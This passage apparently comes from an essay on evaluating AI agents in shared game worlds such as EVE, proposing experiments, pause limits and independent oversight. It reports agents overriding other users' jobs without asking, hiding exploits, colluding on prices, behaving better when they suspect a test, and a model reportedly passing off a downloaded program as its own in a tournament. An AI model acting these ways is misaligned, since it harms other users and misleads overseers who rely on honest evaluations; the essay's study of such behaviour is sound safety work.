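The teams failed for different reasons. With the computing budget, fewer agents did anything as the group grew, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of 4 to 10% in groups of 16. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, but Opus 5 never did. Runs with these takeovers usually scored higher, so scoring only total value would have rewarded agents for overriding other users.

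Among the personal assistants, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request but often ordered before reading it. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's earlier failures, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them unchanged. In the clinic, firmer instructions to book patients the same day and act on what other callers said raised Opus 5's success from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

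Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to ease as AI systems got better at communicating. These results suggest that being able to send messages isn't enough by itself, since Opus 5's clinic team did better when its agents could share notes on patients but not send messages. The repairs worked because the researchers controlled the whole system. Nobody can instruct all the agents that a thousand strangers run, but a game's operator could apply a rule, such as the one about reading messages, to every agent that connects.

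In *Worse Together*, unlike in an online world, the researchers knew the best possible outcome and could run the same situation many times. But each run was short, the agents had no reputations to lose, and no people took part. AI models helped to write the scenarios, and the researchers didn't compare the Claude models' judgments of takeovers and made-up claims with human judgments. In a game that lasts for years, agents could learn to trust each other or find better ways to take advantage of each other.

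### The plan for the EVE games

Moufarek and Bolton describe three stages. The research begins in a copy of *EVE Online* that is not connected to live players. It then moves to *EVE Frontier*, a separate game in the same universe, to study how people and agents can live together in a persistent world. The partners would consider bringing agents to *EVE Online* itself and to *EVE Vanguard*, a shooter set in the same universe, only when the agents' abilities are "mature".

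The order is sensible because an agent can do more harm at each stage. *EVE Frontier* is also a demanding test, since players can program some of its structures and so change what happens in the world. The operator has already tried AI pilots there, in a 320-kilometre race announced in EVE Frontier's *Can A Machine Fly The Frontier?* A race tests whether an agent can steer, but is little guide to how it would trade or keep a promise.

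However, the condition for reaching the live games concerns ability, and an able agent can do more damage than a clumsy one. A safety condition might instead require that agents spend six months among volunteers without driving more of them away than usual. Moufarek and Bolton set no such condition. Their stated research aims are for agents to learn continually, remember, plan over months, and handle cooperation and competition among many players.

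### An experiment with different shares of agents

To learn how agents affect a world of people, an operator needs to compare worlds with different numbers of agents. *EVE*'s players all share one universe and its prices, so its operator would have to open several small worlds with the same rules and randomly assign a number of agents to each.

The operator should set the agents' share by hours played rather than by number of accounts, because agents, like *RuneScape*'s bots, can play all day. If 5% of accounts were agents playing 24 hours a day and the rest were people playing two, the agents would account for 39% of playing time. In a world of 1,200 people who each play two hours a day, 25 such agents would account for 20% of playing time and 100 would account for 50%.

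Extra playing time affects a world whether or not the players are AI. For example, more miners lower the price of ore. Some worlds should therefore get simple scripts that play for the same number of hours as the AI agents. There would then be five kinds of world: one with people only, two with AI agents at 20% and 50%, and two with scripts at the same levels.

The number of worlds depends on how much identical worlds differ by chance. If σ is the standard deviation of their price changes, the formula used for Aura's experiment puts the number of worlds of each kind needed to detect a difference of d at roughly

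n = 16 × σ² / d²

If prices in identical worlds differed by a standard deviation of 10 percentage points after a month, detecting a 20-point difference would take about 4 worlds of each kind, or 20 worlds and 24,000 people in all. Detecting a 10-point difference would take 16 of each kind, or 80 worlds and 96,000 people, which is more than a third of *EVE*'s monthly players. The smaller version would use 500 AI agents, which would cost about $1.7 million a month at the price of the *Minecraft* run, so a real experiment would probably use cheaper models or detect only large effects.

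The operator would then track four outcomes, and decide in advance what would make it pause the agents. The limits here are examples:

| Outcome | Measure | Pause the agents in a world if |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Cost of a fixed basket of goods, compared with worlds without agents | the basket costs 30% more or less for two weeks running |
| Exploits | Share of the flaws agents use that they also report | an agent copies goods or currency |
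| Collusion | Prices compared with the known cost of production | agents agree to shut people out of a market |
| Departures | Share of the original players who have stopped logging in | it is 5 percentage points higher than in worlds without agents |

Counting reports would be a poor measure of exploits, because an agent that hides every flaw it finds reports as few as an agent that finds none. The operator could instead plant 20 harmless flaws and check the logs to see which ones agents used. If agents used 15 and reported 3 of those, their reporting rate would be 20%. *SpaceMolt*'s developers say that agents are very good at finding faults but don't always recognise them as faults. When a delay left some ships stuck between star systems, several agents wrote in their logs about being trapped in hyperspace.

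High prices don't prove collusion either, as the argument over technetium showed. The operator knows every recipe, so it can work out what a good costs to make, and it could open a shop that undercuts the agents for a week. Competing sellers already charge close to cost and have little room to respond, whereas a cartel could cut its prices sharply and raise them again once the shop closed, as Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs did after a rival's price cut. In some worlds the operator should also run the sellers on several different models, to see whether prices match merely because the sellers share a model.

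The operator has to count everyone who started, including the players who left. Suppose 1,000 people join each of two worlds. In the world with agents, 300 leave and 80% of the rest enjoy the game, leaving 560 happy players. In the world without agents, 100 leave and 70% of the rest enjoy it, leaving 630. A survey of current players would favour the first world because the people who disliked it most have gone.

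Fixing the limits beforehand stops the operator from explaining away a bad result after spending the money. But frequent checks also cause false alarms. If four outcomes are each checked weekly for 12 weeks, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a world in which nothing was wrong would have about a 38% chance of at least one pause, assuming the checks are independent. That is acceptable for a safety rule because a pause is a minor disruption, but it would be a mistake to count each pause as evidence of harm.

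At the end, the operator should switch off all the agents in some of the worlds at once, because tests that only add agents would not show the risk of removing them. If people have come to depend on agents for ore or transport, shortages will follow, much as *SpaceMolt*'s copper faction fell apart without its leader.

### Objections to testing in game worlds

An offline copy of *EVE* has no people in it, so it can't show whether players would leave, retaliate or learn to cheat the agents. After OpenAI Five beat the world champions, a few of the teams that played it during one weekend found ways to win repeatedly. Simulated players are a doubtful substitute. In *SpaceMolt*, computer-run pirates send fake distress calls in the names of real players, and the agents that come to the rescue are fooled every time. *EVE*'s players would presumably stop responding after a few ambushes. The offline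 stage is still useful for finding faults that don't depend on human players, such as a way to copy goods or a price war between agents, but finding none gives little reassurance about the next stage.

Agents may also behave better when they recognise a test. Suppose an agent breaks a rule at 10% of opportunities when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does, and it suspects a test 90% of the time. Researchers would then see it break the rule at only 1% of opportunities. They could tell some agents that nobody checks the logs and compare them with the rest, but this works only if the agents believe it. A long experiment in a busy world may look less like a test than a short, tidy scenario. It is still a game, though, and an agent that lies in *EVE* because the rules allow lying may be honest when it handles someone's rent.

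Agents can also defeat a test without hiding anything. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026), the model reportedly downloaded one of the best human-written *StarCraft* programs and ran it during a tournament meant for programs that models had written. Its score alone would have made it look like a much better programmer than it was. The experiment would need to record what agents do outside the game as well as inside it. Otherwise, an agent that hired human players or bought gold from gold farmers would appear to be an excellent trader.

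Consent is harder to obtain in a shared world than in a match. *StarCraft II* players could choose whether to face AlphaStar, and those who declined lost nothing. A player who declined to meet agents in *EVE*'s single universe would still buy ore at prices that the agents had influenced. Separate worlds solve this, because players who don't want to take part can stay on the main server. The operator could tell volunteers that agents are present without identifying them, then reveal the agents' accounts when the experiment ends. But volunteers probably like AI more than other players do, so the experiment would underestimate how many people would leave if agents were added to the main server.

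The partners also have their own interests. Google sells access to Gemini, which already powers Aura Guidance, and Fenris Creations earns money when people play, so a finding that agents drive people away or quietly fix prices would be awkward for both companies. Moufarek and Bolton hope for new kinds of play and for agents that could help studios test their games. Hilmar Pétursson, who runs Fenris, wants to learn how people and AI can live together "before we have to contend with the same questions in real life".

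Operators' interests distort some measurements more than others. An operator loses money when players quit, so it has good reason to count departures carefully, but less reason to look for collusion among agents whose owners pay to play and whose victims don't notice. Outside researchers could reduce this problem if they had access to the logs, a plan published before the experiment began, and the right to publish whatever they found. Someone who doesn't work on the product should also have the power to pause the agents.
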